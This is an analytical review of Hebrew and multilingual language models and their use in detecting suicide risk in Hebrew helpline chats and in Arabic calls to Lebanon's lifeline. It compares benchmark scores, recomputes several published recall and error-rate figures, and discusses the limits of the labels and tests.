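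| Multilingual BERT | 74.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| AlephBERTGimmel | 68.0 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| DictaBERT | 77.0 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| mmBERT | 77.8 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| NeoDictaBERT | 82.8 | 87.0 | 89.6 |
| NeoDictaBERT-bilingual | 87.5 | 90.4 | 89.6 |

Since AlephBERTGimmel, scores have risen a great deal on question answering but hardly at all on sentiment. If the sentiment test holds a fifth of the cleaned comments, or about 1,700, each score near 90% has a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 points either way, so the four Hebrew-focused encoders are tied on sentiment. Whether multilingual encoders lag in Hebrew depends on the task. mmBERT is slightly ahead of DictaBERT at answering questions but almost 15 points behind at finding names, where it also trails the older multilingual BERT.

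Some of these scores come from earlier papers, and small differences between them are unreliable. AlephBERTGimmel's 85.3 for names matches the figure Gueta and colleagues reported for text already split into grammatical units, while multilingual BERT's 79.1 matches their figure for ordinary written words. AlephBERTGimmel scored 86.3 on ordinary written words.

The newer encoders accept 4,096 tokens, eight times as many as AlephBERT. For long chats, this matters more than one point of F1. AlephBERT is still in use, and helpline researchers have adapted it to crisis chats. *MiqraBERT* (2026), a study of parallel passages in the Hebrew Bible, favours it as a base model because of its test results and small size.

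### Hebrew LLMs and much larger general models

*Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Hebrew NLP* (2022) notes that papers introducing Hebrew models had compared them with only one multilingual model, multilingual BERT. For a while, the view that Hebrew needs its own models rested on this weak comparison. After fine-tuning, mT5, a larger multilingual model that generates text, beat all the earlier results on the paper's set of Hebrew tasks.

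Today's Hebrew LLMs are themselves general models with more training. The largest Dicta-LM 3.0 model began as a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The chat version's scores on five Hebrew tasks, next to those of three general models, were:

| Task | Dicta-LM 24B | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 56.9 | 44.5 | 29.5 | 37.8 |
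| Translation into Hebrew | 30.1 | 26.7 | 17.1 | 19.3 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 78.1 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 83.5 |
| Israeli trivia | 60.1 | 45.5 | 53.8 | 60.1 |
| Vowel marks | 86.9 | 60.2 | 45.4 | 4.1 |

The scores for summaries and translation come from comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models of 2025. Another LLM, GPT-4o, chose the better text each time, and a tie counted as half a win. A model level with Gemini would score 50, so GPT-4o slightly preferred Dicta-LM's summaries to Gemini's and clearly preferred Gemini's translations. Hebrew readers might not agree with GPT-4o's choices.

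Adding vowel marks, the task in the last row, requires a model to decide whether נעל means "shoe" or "locked", but also to take words apart letter by letter. Llama may fail at handling the letters while understanding the sentence, since it got only 4% of words right on this task but was best at working out whom a pronoun refers to. Dicta-LM's developers also rewarded their 24B chat model for correct vowel marks during training, though not on the test sentences. Their 12B chat model, which did not go through that stage, still beat a Gemma model of the same size by 76 to 52.

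Dicta-LM 24B came fourth, with an average of 72.5, on a separate set of six Hebrew tests for models without chat training. Mistral Large, a general model five times its size, led with 75.7. Dicta-LM had the best score for facts about Israel, at 82.7, but scored 68.7 on sentiment, compared with 77.5 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A helpline would probably care more about the sentiment score.

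The largest commercial models have almost closed the gap on knowledge questions, at least in the languages for which their developers publish results. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for the company's Claude models on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. Subtracting those percentages from 100 gives the share of its English score that each model loses in another language:

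| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Hindi | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Yoruba | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

The company's list leaves out Hebrew, although Global-MMLU includes it. For the languages on the list, the strongest model loses at most 1.5% of its English score. However, expressing gaps as percentages of the English score makes them look small. If Haiku 5.5 answered 90% of the English questions correctly, a 13% loss in Yoruba would mean a score of 78.3% and an error rate of 21.7%, more than double the 10% in English.

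Accuracy alone is now little reason to prefer a single-language model for general knowledge questions in a widely written language. There is more reason to use one when the task depends on the language itself, as with names and vowel marks, or when a service has to run the model on its own computers because its chats are confidential. An encoder the size of the original BERT has about 110 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Mistral Large.

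### Too little Hebrew, or too little room for it

A gap may arise because the model was trained on too little Hebrew, in which case the remedy is more Hebrew text. It may also arise because the model has too little capacity, since many languages share one vocabulary and one set of parameters. The remedy is then a larger or more specialised model.

Dicta-LM 3.0 is good evidence for the first explanation. Its developers further trained three general models, mostly on Hebrew, without making them larger. The average on six Hebrew tests rose from 66.0 to 72.5 for the 24B model, from 53.7 to 66.5 for the 12B model, and from 43.3 to 51.5 for the 1.7B model. Their English averages changed by no more than two points, so the models could evidently improve in Hebrew without losing much English. Much of the 24B model's improvement, though, was in local knowledge. Its score for facts about Israel rose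 by 24 points, while its sentiment score rose by two and its question-answering score fell slightly.

AlephBERT's lead over HeBERT is weaker evidence that more training text helps, because AlephBERT also had a larger vocabulary. Seker and colleagues credit the two together, and AlephBERTGimmel later improved about as much at recognising names from a larger vocabulary with no extra text.

One argument that multilingual models have too little capacity for Hebrew is that Hebrew has only about 2% of the entries in multilingual BERT's vocabulary. The number of layers also matters. Gueta and colleagues' small model had the same training text and vocabulary as AlephBERTGimmel but six layers instead of 12, and its F1 for names was 78.9 instead of 86.3. This shows that a smaller model does worse in Hebrew, but it doesn't directly show that other languages take up capacity that Hebrew needs.

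The two versions of NeoDictaBERT test more directly whether English crowds out Hebrew. Both have 28 layers. The Hebrew-only version processed about 278 billion tokens of Hebrew, counting repeats. The bilingual version processed about 294 billion tokens of Hebrew and 440 billion of English, based on its stated mix of 40% Hebrew and 60% English. It did better than the Hebrew-only version on names and question answering and equally well on sentiment, so sharing a model with English did no visible harm. English may not be the reason it did better, because it also has its own vocabulary and longer training. Its developers also fine-tuned it for search using only English examples. In a Hebrew search competition it scored 0.404, compared with 0.397 for the multilingual model in the standard set-up. The gain is tiny, but it required no Hebrew search examples, and labelled examples are what helplines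 lack most.

Handling two languages in one encoder is much easier than handling 104. In Anthropic's figures, the gap is wider for the smallest model than for the largest, by less than two points in Spanish, three in Arabic and more than eleven in Yoruba. Model capacity and the amount of training text probably both matter here, because a small model has less capacity and the languages with the least text lose the most when capacity is short. The models differ in more than size, so the figures can't separate the two causes.

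### What a helpline cannot learn from these tests

The texts in these tests are very unlike a crisis chat. The Hebrew question-answering test draws on Wikipedia and a technology news site. The pronoun test and Global-MMLU are translated from English, although people corrected some of Global-MMLU's translations. Even the sentiment comments, which are informal, are public replies to posts by Israel's president in the summer of 2014. AlephBERT may have learned slang and careless spelling from the tweets it was trained on, which should help with chat messages, but each tweet stands alone, whereas a volunteer comes to understand someone gradually during a 40-minute chat.

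Dicta-LM's chat training has a related weakness. Its developers produced most of the Hebrew conversations by translating English ones with their own model. Training data produced this way may contain few examples of how Hebrew speakers talk about despair.

Sentiment is also the wrong thing to measure for a crisis line. Most people who contact one write negative things, whether or not they are thinking of suicide, and a possible warning sign, such as a message about giving one's sister the cat, might be classed as neutral. Chriqui and Yahav's emotion detector, HebEMO, comes closer because it looks for sadness and fear in comments on news about Covid-19. Its F1 scores were between 0.78 and 0.97 for every emotion except surprise. But Chriqui and Yahav excluded labels on which annotators disagreed too much, which removed the hardest cases from the test. Helpline specialists also disagree about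 some chats, and a model on a live helpline has to handle those.

A multiple-choice exam doesn't show what share of people at risk a model would identify, or where to set the threshold for an alarm. It also reveals little about how a model treats the person writing. Anthropic reports that Claude behaves somewhat differently across languages, and compares the values it expresses in English and Arabic on scales such as warmth versus rigour. A model could answer exam questions equally well in both languages and still be less warm in one of them.

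Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across all 42 languages of Global-MMLU, and 93.0% on a test in English and ten Indian languages, including Hindi and Telugu. It gives no separate scores for individual languages. Nothing suggests that the model does poorly in Hebrew, but a Hebrew helpline that wants to be sure would need to run the Hebrew questions itself.

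## Risk detection in Hebrew helpline chats

The evidence from real crisis chats in Hebrew comes from Sahar's records. Since 2022, overlapping teams of Israeli researchers have used these records to build a series of risk detectors. The two main ones, SI-BERT and later SR-BERT, each improved on earlier methods at finding chats that volunteers had marked as suicidal. The researchers compared the two only with each other and with simpler Hebrew methods, so the results measure how much a Hebrew model gains from being adapted to a helpline, not how Hebrew compares with other languages.

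### What made a chat positive

*Detecting Suicide Risk in Online Counseling Services* (Bialer, Izmaylov and colleagues, 2022) started from 44,506 chats held between 2017 and January 2022. Volunteers had labelled 17,564 of them, 3,097 (17.6%) as positive. A chat was positive if the volunteer reported in the post-chat survey that the subject of suicide had come up.

The 2022 wording is looser than the rule Grimland and colleagues give for the same 17,564 chats and 3,097 positives, which requires a direct statement of suicidal thoughts. Under the 2022 wording, a chat could count as positive because the volunteer asked about suicide and the person said no. In a similar example from Bialer and colleagues, SI-BERT classed the sentence "I don't want to die" as suicidal thinking, and the psychologists on the team approved, reasoning that thinking about suicide is different from intending it. A detector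 trained on these labels learns to find chats in which suicide was a topic, so "at risk" in the figures below means only that the topic came up.

### From AlephBERT to SI-BERT

Bialer and colleagues chose AlephBERT because it had beaten HeBERT on general Hebrew tests, and adapted it in three steps:

1. They added 1,000 entries to its vocabulary, taking the most frequent words in the chats that AlephBERT lacked. Many concerned distress, such as the Hebrew for "suicidal", "desperate" and "abandoned". Before this step, 5% of the words in the chats had no entry of their own, and afterwards about 4%.
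2. They continued its original training on all 44,506 chats, including the 27,000 without labels.
3. They fine-tuned it on the labelled chats.

SI-BERT takes as input up to the first 512 tokens of the help-seeker's side of the conversation, which cuts off the end of 21% of the chats. The researchers also tried the last 512 tokens, the volunteer's side, and both sides together, but the opening of the help-seeker's side gave the best results.

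Separately, they read 200 random positive chats and listed 67 phrases that mention suicide explicitly, which psychologists then vetted. They kept those 200 chats out of the tests. A logistic regression estimates the probability of risk from how many times each phrase occurs. The full system, which the paper calls the ensemble, combines that probability with SI-BERT's.

The next table applies the published scores to 1,000 chats, of which 176 would be positive. Each score is an average over five rounds, each with a different fifth of the study's chats held back for testing.

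| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall | Precision | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors trained on the chats | 86% | 29% | 75% | 51 | 125 | 17 |
| 67-phrase lexicon | 82% | 38% | 78% | 67 | 109 | 19 |
| AlephBERT, fine-tuned only | 84% | 35% (corrected) | 70% | 62 | 114 | 26 |
| SI-BERT | 87% | 45% | 71% | 79 | 97 | 32 |
| Ensemble | 91% | 51% | 76% | 90 | 86 | 28 |

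The paper prints a recall of 42% for AlephBERT without the first two steps, but that can't be right. It also gives a precision of 70% and an F1 of 47%, and recall follows from those two:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1) = 0.47 × 0.70 / (1.40 − 0.47) ≈ 35%.

The printed F2 of 39% also implies a recall of 35%. This correction makes adaptation look better, because the new words and the extra training on chats now add ten points of recall instead of three. Ten points means 17 more people found in every 1,000 chats.

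The paper also understates how much the system reduced missed cases. It reports a fall from 10.96% of all chats to 8.60% and calls this an 11% decrease, but the relative decrease is 21.5%. The starting figure matches the lexicon's recall, so the comparison is with the lexicon alone.

AlephBERT without adaptation ranked the chats slightly worse than the word vectors did, with a ROC-AUC of 84% against 86%, although it found more people at risk at the threshold used. Word vectors are a much older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. But Bialer and colleagues had trained theirs on Sahar's chats, whereas AlephBERT had learned from 1.9 billion words of general text. For ranking chats by risk, the small amount of helpline text was at least as useful as the much larger general corpus. A multilingual model trained further on Sahar's chats might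 also have beaten plain AlephBERT, so a Hebrew model may not be the best choice for a Hebrew helpline.

SI-BERT's extra training covered the whole collection, including the text, but not the labels, of the chats later used for testing. This gave it a small advantage that a deployed detector would not have.

The ensemble misses almost half of the positive chats. It raises few false alarms, about 28 in 1,000 chats, so a helpline could probably handle the extra alarms from a lower threshold, which would find more people at risk.

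Lexicons alone have also improved. The 20-theme lexicon that Grimland and colleagues used in 2025, again with logistic regression and no neural network, had a recall of 48.4% and a precision of 72.8%, about the same as SI-BERT. Its ROC-AUC was 84.7%, so it ranked chats less well than SI-BERT did. The two studies divided the chats differently, so a difference of a few points between them means little. Still, a list of phrases that a psychologist can read and correct comes surprisingly close to a fine-tuned encoder. The lexicon matches phrases almost literally, allowing only for common variations in wording and punctuation, so it may miss someone who expresses despair in an unusual way.

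### In the first minutes

A risk alert is most useful while the person is still in the chat. When Bialer and colleagues gave the ensemble only the first 20% of each chat, its ROC-AUC was 82%, compared with 91% for complete chats.

The lexicon did badly early in the chat. Of the positive cases, 73% contained one of its 67 phrases somewhere in the chat, but only 38% contained one in the first fifth. Bialer and colleagues suspect that people hint before they speak openly, and that some open up only because the volunteer has noticed the hint and asked. SI-BERT can respond to some of these hints. It flagged "I feel like life is too much for me", which matches no phrase in the lexicon.

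These tests make early detection look somewhat easier than it is. Nobody knows when a chat has reached 20% of its length until it has ended. A detector in use would have to rescore the chat every few messages, and each new score could raise another false alarm. The tests leave out those alarms because they count only one verdict per chat, at a fixed point.

### Women and men, younger and older

Bialer and colleagues also checked whether the ensemble worked equally well for different groups of Hebrew speakers:

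| Group | Chats | Positive | ROC-AUC | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | 4,179 | 15% | 90% | 52% |
| 18 to 30 | 9,066 | 19% | 90% | 55% |
| 31 to 64 | 4,164 | 17% | 91% | 56% |
| 65 and over | 145 | 12% | 93% | 58% |
| Women | 12,074 | 18% | 90% | 55% |
| Men | 5,343 | 17% | 91% | 55% |

The model scores almost the same for women and men, even though Hebrew verbs and adjectives are gendered and women wrote more than twice as many of the chats as men. Vocabulary also differs by age, and 39% of the distinct words in the youngest group's chats never occur in chats from people aged 31 to 64. The model scores best for people over 64, the group with the least evidence. Only about 17 of their chats were positive, far too few to tell whether the model really does well for them.

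Risk varied across finer age bands. In Grimland and colleagues' breakdown, 20.5% of chats from people aged 18 to 20, the age of military service in Israel, were positive, as were 21.4% of those from people over 40. The phrases associated with risk also differed slightly by age and sex. Mentions of an earlier suicide attempt were the strongest sign of risk in every age group, especially among those under 18. Loneliness predicted risk in women's chats but not clearly in men's. The effect of loneliness was small, and the researchers did not test whether the differences between women and men could be due to chance.

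None of this covers people who mix languages. Before the 2022 tests, the researchers removed every non-Hebrew character, so the model would not receive sentences in Russian or Arabic, or Hebrew typed in Latin letters. If someone switched languages to say what was hardest to say, the model could not detect it, but the chat would still count as an ordinary miss.

### SR-BERT and the whole conversation

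SI-BERT's input excludes the volunteer's messages. In an excerpt from a later paper, the suicide risk becomes clear only when the person answers a clarifying question, and the answer makes no sense without the question. Izmaylov, Bialer and colleagues built SR-BERT to process both sides of a full-length chat (*Combining Psychological Theory with Language Models for Suicide Risk Detection*, 2023).

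AlephBERT turns each message into a list of 768 numbers, and another 12 numbers mark whether the help-seeker or the volunteer wrote it. A second network then processes these lists in order, much as AlephBERT processes the words of a sentence, and produces a representation of the conversation. Because AlephBERT handles one message at a time, its 512-token limit no longer cuts off long chats.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained the network on four tasks that used chats without their risk labels. In three of them, it learned how conversations go by writing the next message, restoring a hidden one, and putting shuffled messages back in order. The fourth added psychological knowledge from a new lexicon of 3,094 sentences in 25 themes. Suicide prevention specialists took much of the lexicon from the Columbia scale and from standard questionnaires on depression, hopelessness and the feeling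 of being a burden. With most of a chat's messages hidden, the network estimated how often each theme occurred in the chat. The researchers kept only the five most useful themes because that worked better on their validation data.

In the message about giving one's sister the cat, "It'll be easier for everyone when I'm not around" is close in meaning to "better without me", one of the lexicon's phrases for feeling like a burden. A search for exact phrases would miss it, but a network that has learned what usually surrounds such phrases might detect it.

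This time the researchers used one fixed division of the data, with 15% of the labelled chats, about 2,635, held back for the test. Per 1,000 chats the results were:

| Model | ROC-AUC | Recall | Precision | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with SI-BERT, run again | 91.3% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 106 | 70 | 44 |
| SR-BERT without the lexicon task | 92.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 128 | 48 | 59 |
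| SR-BERT | 92.1% | 78.3% | 68.9% | 138 | 38 | 62 |

SR-BERT misses 38 people, compared with 70 for the older system, a large improvement with only 18 more false alarms. Some of the improvement may come from the threshold for flagging chats. Between the two papers, the older system's recall rose from 51% to 60% and its precision fell from 76% to 71%, while its ROC-AUC stayed at 91%, as happens when a model ranks chats as before but flags more of them. SR-BERT also flags more chats than the older system, and its ROC-AUC is less than one point higher. Comparing the two systems' recall at the same number of false alarms would separate the effect of better ranking from that of the threshold.

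In a longer journal version, *Combining domain knowledge with large language models for predicting suicide risk*, Izmaylov, Segal and colleagues compared SR-BERT with and without the lexicon task at different thresholds. Wherever recall was above 50%, the version with the task had higher precision. They kept the test chats out of all training. The false omission rate was 0.083 for the older system, 0.071 for SR-BERT without the lexicon task and 0.052 with it. The fall from 0.083 to 0.052 is 37%. The paper gives 26.7%, but that is the fall from 0.071 to 0.052.

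The volunteer's messages may help SR-BERT partly because they reveal what the volunteer already suspects. Volunteers who suspect suicide risk ask about it, and the same volunteers later label the chat. A model that relies on their questions would be better at reproducing their judgement than at catching cases they overlooked, where a second opinion matters most. The journal paper found only a weak link between the number of turns in a chat and risk, but a single direct question could reveal the volunteer's suspicion. Retesting SR-BERT without the volunteer's messages would show how much it relies on them.

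### When nobody uses the word

The journal paper includes a harder test that excludes chats containing any of the 67 explicit phrases. SR-BERT's F2 on this test was about 53%, compared with 76% on the full test in the 2023 paper.

Part of this drop occurs because F2 depends on how common positive cases are. An explicit phrase appears in 73% of positive chats. If only those chats were removed, about 5% of the remaining chats would be positive, and F2 would fall to about 64% even if SR-BERT's recall and specificity did not change. The rest of the drop probably occurs because the remaining positive cases are harder to detect. Explicit phrases also appear in chats that are not about suicide. Izmaylov and colleagues mention one such chat, in which someone with a stomach ache wrote that they wanted to die.

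The comparison between the two versions of SR-BERT doesn't have this problem, because both were tested on the same chats. F2 was about 35% without the lexicon task and about 18 points higher with it. This gain is much larger than on the full test, which suggests that the psychological themes help most when the person never names suicide. In the 2023 paper, the advantage from these themes was largest at the beginning of a chat and then shrank, but in the journal version it grew towards the end.

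A specialist read some of the chats the model got wrong and found that general risk was often hard to detect when the person raised many topics or talked around the subject for a long time. Missed cases of imminent danger tended to be short chats that the person had abruptly ended, so there was no more context that could have helped the model.

### Imminent danger

Volunteers gave their highest rating, immediate or imminent risk, to only 172 of the labelled chats, just under 1%. Because there are so few, a model trained on all chats at once learns little about them.

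In the journal paper, Izmaylov and colleagues therefore split the task in two. SR-BERT first classifies whether a chat involves any suicide risk. If it does, a second model classifies the risk as general or imminent. The researchers trained this second model only on chats with risk, about 5% of which are imminent cases. For comparison, they trained a single "flat" model to sort chats into all three classes.

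The test contained very few imminent chats. The published percentages are multiples of 1/23, and they fit these counts:

| Model | Found, of 23 | False alarms | Recall | 95% interval for recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 7 | 17% (corrected) | 7% to 37% | 36% |
| Two-stage | 9 | 12 | 39% | 22% to 59% | 43% |
| Two-stage, rebalanced training data | 14 | 21 | 61% | 41% to 78% | 40% |

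The flat model's recall must be 17% (4 of 23 cases), not the 27% the paper reports, because four cases found, 19 missed and seven false alarms give exactly the paper's precision of 36.36%, F1 of 23.53% and F2 of 19.42%. With that correction, the two-stage design more than doubles the flat model's recall.

If the two-stage model performed as it did in the test on all of Sahar's 175 chats a day, it would raise about four true alarms of imminent danger a week and five or six false ones, and would miss six or seven cases. In the test, it classed all 14 of the cases it missed as general risk, so a supervisor would still have received an alarm, though a less urgent one. The flat model classed two of the 23 imminent-danger cases as free of risk.

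This protection comes with more false alarms. In the two-stage system, the first model flagged 15% of the chats without any risk. These false alarms made up about 124 of every 1,000 chats overall, compared with about 67 for the flat model. The first model's figure is also twice the number in the 2023 results for SR-BERT, although the journal paper describes the two as the same model.

For the last row of the table, the researchers rebalanced the training data by removing many of the general-risk chats, repeating the imminent-risk ones, and varying the repeats by swapping phrases for others on the same lexicon theme. This recipe had the best recall of the six in the paper's table, but all six were tested on the same 23 cases, and the best performer in such a comparison usually does less well on new data. When the two-stage model was given only the first 20% of a chat, its F2 was 5% before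 rebalancing, which fits finding one of the 23 cases, and 39% after, which fits finding ten. Signs of imminent danger may therefore be present early in a chat, though it would take many more cases to be confident.

The small numbers also explain why the two-stage model scored lower for women, with an F2 for imminent risk of 48%, compared with 70% for men. The paper reads this gap as a sign of bias, but with 23 cases in all, perhaps eight of them from men, one or two different answers would change the men's figure a great deal.

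*Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) drew on more data: 312 chats with imminent risk and 2,997 with general risk, from 2019 to 2023. It used a logistic regression on 38 lexicon themes, rather than a neural network, to distinguish the two kinds. The model's ROC-AUC was 68.8%, its recall 49.2% and its precision 46.7%. These scores can't be compared directly with the two-stage model's, because that model also had to classify the much larger number of chats without any risk.

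A chat counted as imminent in this study if the volunteer and the supervisor decided to bring in the police or the child protection bureau. The strongest predictor was talk of a specific plan with the intention to carry it out. Such talk also prompts volunteers to call the supervisor, so the model may have partly learned the helpline's procedure, as Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge. Suicidal thoughts without a plan also predicted imminent risk. Because these thoughts do not routinely set off a rescue, this is better evidence that the model detected something about the person.

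Among people already at risk, those who used phrases about depression, emotional pain or being a burden were less likely to be in imminent danger. Yet in the 2023 paper, being a burden was one of the five themes that best separated suicidal chats from the rest. A helpline that ranked its queue by a general risk score could therefore put someone with long-standing despair ahead of someone who is about to attempt suicide.

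### No multilingual model among the rivals

The 2022 paper compared its ensemble with word vectors, word frequencies, a general Hebrew psychological lexicon, the 67 phrases, plain AlephBERT and SI-BERT. The researchers compared SR-BERT with document vectors, two lexicons, the 2022 ensemble and SR-BERT without its lexicon task. All of these baselines work on Hebrew alone. The researchers did not fine-tune multilingual BERT on the chats or run an English model on translated chats.

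The results are strong evidence that adapting a Hebrew encoder to a helpline's own conversations, and to what psychologists know about risk, finds many more people at risk than fine-tuning alone. They can't show that a multilingual encoder would have done worse after the same adaptation. General tests don't settle this either, because the performance gap between multilingual BERT and AlephBERT varied by task, and nobody knows which of those tasks is most like risk detection.

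The journal paper gives two reasons for leaving out generative models such as ChatGPT: sending confidential chats to an outside company was unacceptable, and no open generative model for Hebrew was yet available to run in-house. The second reason no longer holds, because the Dicta-LM 3.0 models are open. When work on SI-BERT began, neither reason applied to multilingual encoders, which were free to download and small enough to run in-house.

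Later work on Sahar's chats has mostly turned to other questions. In *Predicting suicide risk in real‐time crisis hotline chats*, Grimland (2024) again reports that SR-BERT did best, and examines which psychological themes predict risk. Astrin and colleagues use both Hebrew and Arabic chats, but to draft replies rather than detect risk. In *A Hybrid Inductive-Deductive Approach for Resource-Efficient Suicide Risk Detection in Counseling Conversations*, Franco, Segal and Gal (2026) had LLMs label individual messages and then trained a compact classifier on those labels. They aimed to reduce labelling effort, let helplines run the classifier with little computing power, and show where in a chat the risk appears. The classifier beat strong baselines, but the study does not present a comparison between languages.

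Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, come closer, because they worked with thousands of Hebrew chats and with English posts from Reddit, a discussion site. They studied how to explain a model's alarm to a counsellor. One layer of the explanation highlights the messages that contributed most to the alarm, using a vote to combine rankings from four methods. A second layer, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, assigns the highlighted messages to themes such as hopelessness. This brought the explanations closer to the ones experts gave, and the counsellors who tried it found them more helpful and easier to understand, with no added mental effort. The results show that the approach can work in two languages. But the Hebrew texts are conversations with a trained volunteer and the English ones are public posts, so a difference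 in scores between them would not be a performance gap in the sense used here.

An Arabic version of SR-BERT, based on the Arabic encoder AraBERT, is being developed. It uses a translation of the risk-factor lexicon that Arabic-speaking psychologists have revised to fit local expressions of distress. It should be useful to the Arabic line, about which little is known. Ma and colleagues cite Sahar's Hebrew-only analysis as an example of this neglect. Like all Sahar's bilingual data, the new model will allow only a weak comparison between Hebrew and Arabic, because the chats in the two languages are different conversations with different labels.

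### Hebrew beside English and German

Scores from different helplines do not show how well models handle each language, so they cannot replace a direct comparison. Bialer and colleagues note that their ROC-AUC of 91% for Hebrew is higher than the 81.5% from an online counselling service in Hong Kong and the 73% from transcribed phone counselling in English. If these figures measured how well models handle a language, risk would be far easier to detect in Hebrew than in English, which is implausible.

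Studies of text-based services are better comparisons for the Hebrew work. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, studied krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25. Broadbent and colleagues' American study of SafeUT is the closest match, because they also trained an encoder further on the service's own messages before fine-tuning it.

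| | Sahar, 2022 | SafeUT | krisenchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Hebrew | English | German |
| Encoder | AlephBERT (Hebrew) | RoBERTa (English) | XLM-RoBERTa (100 languages) |
| Extra training on the service's text | 44,506 chats | 120,000 encounters | none |
| Who set the label | the volunteer in the chat | the counsellor in the chat, a clinical social worker | three trained raters, from transcripts |
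| What counted as positive | suicide came up | moderate risk or above | two grades of risk on the Columbia scale |
| Positive share of the test | 17.6% | 14.7% | about two thirds |
| ROC-AUC | 91% | 90.4% | 89% (average of three classes) |

The three scores are within about two points of each other, but the studies differ too much for this to show that models serve Hebrew speakers as well as English speakers. The German sample left out people under 14 and conversations that were too short or broke off early, which are the ones Sahar's specialist found hardest. The German study also repeated some test cases to make the three classes equal in size. It stopped training when accuracy on the test set stopped improving, which tends to raise the final score.

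If risk were as common in SafeUT's chats as in Sahar's, the SafeUT system, with a recall of 62.0% and a specificity of 92.9%, would find 109 people at risk in every 1,000 chats, miss 67 and raise 59 false alarms. The Hebrew ensemble found 90, missed 86 and raised 28 false alarms per 1,000 chats. Even at the same rate of risk, neither system is clearly better, since SafeUT's finds more people at risk and the Hebrew ensemble takes up less of supervisors' time with false alarms.

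No formula adjusts for differences in what the label means, and Sahar's results show how much those differences can affect scores. On its Hebrew chats, the same kind of lexicon and regression had a ROC-AUC of 84.7% for telling suicidal chats from the rest and 68.8% for telling imminent from general risk. Changing the classification task lowered the score by 16 points, eight times the largest difference between the three countries.

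Labels can also differ in quality. At SafeUT, a team reread the 32 encounters that the counsellor had rated as higher risk than the model had, and agreed with the model in 15 of them. If counsellors on one helpline make more such errors than volunteers on another, the first helpline's model will get a lower score however well it handles the language.

In the German study, Thomas and colleagues compared a multilingual encoder only with German word vectors, which reached a ROC-AUC of 77%. They did not include an encoder trained on German alone. The Israeli studies tested a Hebrew-only encoder but no multilingual one, so none of these studies directly compares the two kinds of encoder. Combining the German and Israeli results can't provide that comparison, because the studies have no chats in common.

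## The same Arabic calls classified in Arabic and in English translation

Ma and colleagues classified the same calls to Lebanon's national lifeline, with the same labels, in Arabic and in English translation. The Hebrew studies lack this direct comparison. The best result came from the English text, even though translation adds errors. However, the evidence for translating first comes from a test with only 18 high-risk calls.

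### From recordings to 383 usable calls

Embrace, a Lebanese mental health centre, runs the lifeline together with a programme of the Ministry of Public Health. It is the only suicide prevention helpline in the country. It promises callers confidentiality, and nobody can edit a recording so that the voice no longer identifies the speaker. Ma and colleagues therefore did all the speech processing inside the helpline:

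1. They selected recordings of five to ten minutes. This left out wrong numbers and silent calls, but also the longest conversations.
2. A speech recogniser from the Whisper family, with settings adapted to Levantine dialect, transcribed each call in overlapping segments.
3. A second Arabic model removed the names of people, places and organisations.
4. Only the redacted Arabic text went to the research team.

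Removing names protects callers but can also remove evidence. If someone says which bridge they are standing on, the transcript loses that detail.

Of the helpline's 987 transcripts, only 545 matched a record in its database. The researchers excluded 17 of these because their records were contradictory, and 438 of the remaining 528 had at least one answer to the Columbia questions. They then dropped calls with incomplete translations and calls whose answers did not settle the risk category. That left 373 calls for the at-risk task and 297 for the high-risk task, with 383 different calls in all. A call counted as positive if any answer was yes, even if others were missing, and as negative only if every answer was no, so missing answers removed only calls without a yes.

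The large multilingual model Qwen2.5-72B translated the transcripts into English. The median call grew from 732 words to 934, because one Arabic word often becomes several in English. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned five LLMs on each version. Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 are general multilingual models, and the two AceGPT models are Arabic-centred. All five had the same training recipe and answered each risk question with yes or no. The researchers also fine-tuned six encoders, four on the Arabic text and two on the English.

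### Sixteen high-risk calls or twelve

The high-risk test had 18 high-risk calls and 42 others. The paper gives the number of false alarms for only two of the ten combinations below. The other eight can be calculated from its macro-F1 and recall, because only one whole number of false alarms is consistent with each pair of scores.

| Model | Arabic: found / false alarms | English: found / false alarms | ROC-AUC, Arabic | ROC-AUC, English |
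|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 5 / 9 | 9 / 7 | 66.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 8 / 3 | 13 / 10 | 87.7% | 81.9% |
| Llama 70B | 10 / 2 | 16 / 6 | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| AceGPT 8B | 6 / 1 | 14 / 7 | 83.1% | 89.4% |
| AceGPT 70B | 12 / 3 | 12 / 4 | 90.6% | 91.3% |

The main comparison is between Llama 70B on English, the model used earlier to illustrate the scores, and AceGPT 70B on Arabic. Llama found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and AceGPT found 12. Llama also raised three more false alarms, so it classified 52 of the 60 calls correctly and AceGPT 51. Their ROC-AUC scores are two points apart, so they order the calls by risk about equally well. Much of the difference in recall may come from Llama's greater tendency to classify calls as high-risk. A helpline could lower AceGPT's threshold, which might recover some of the four-call difference.

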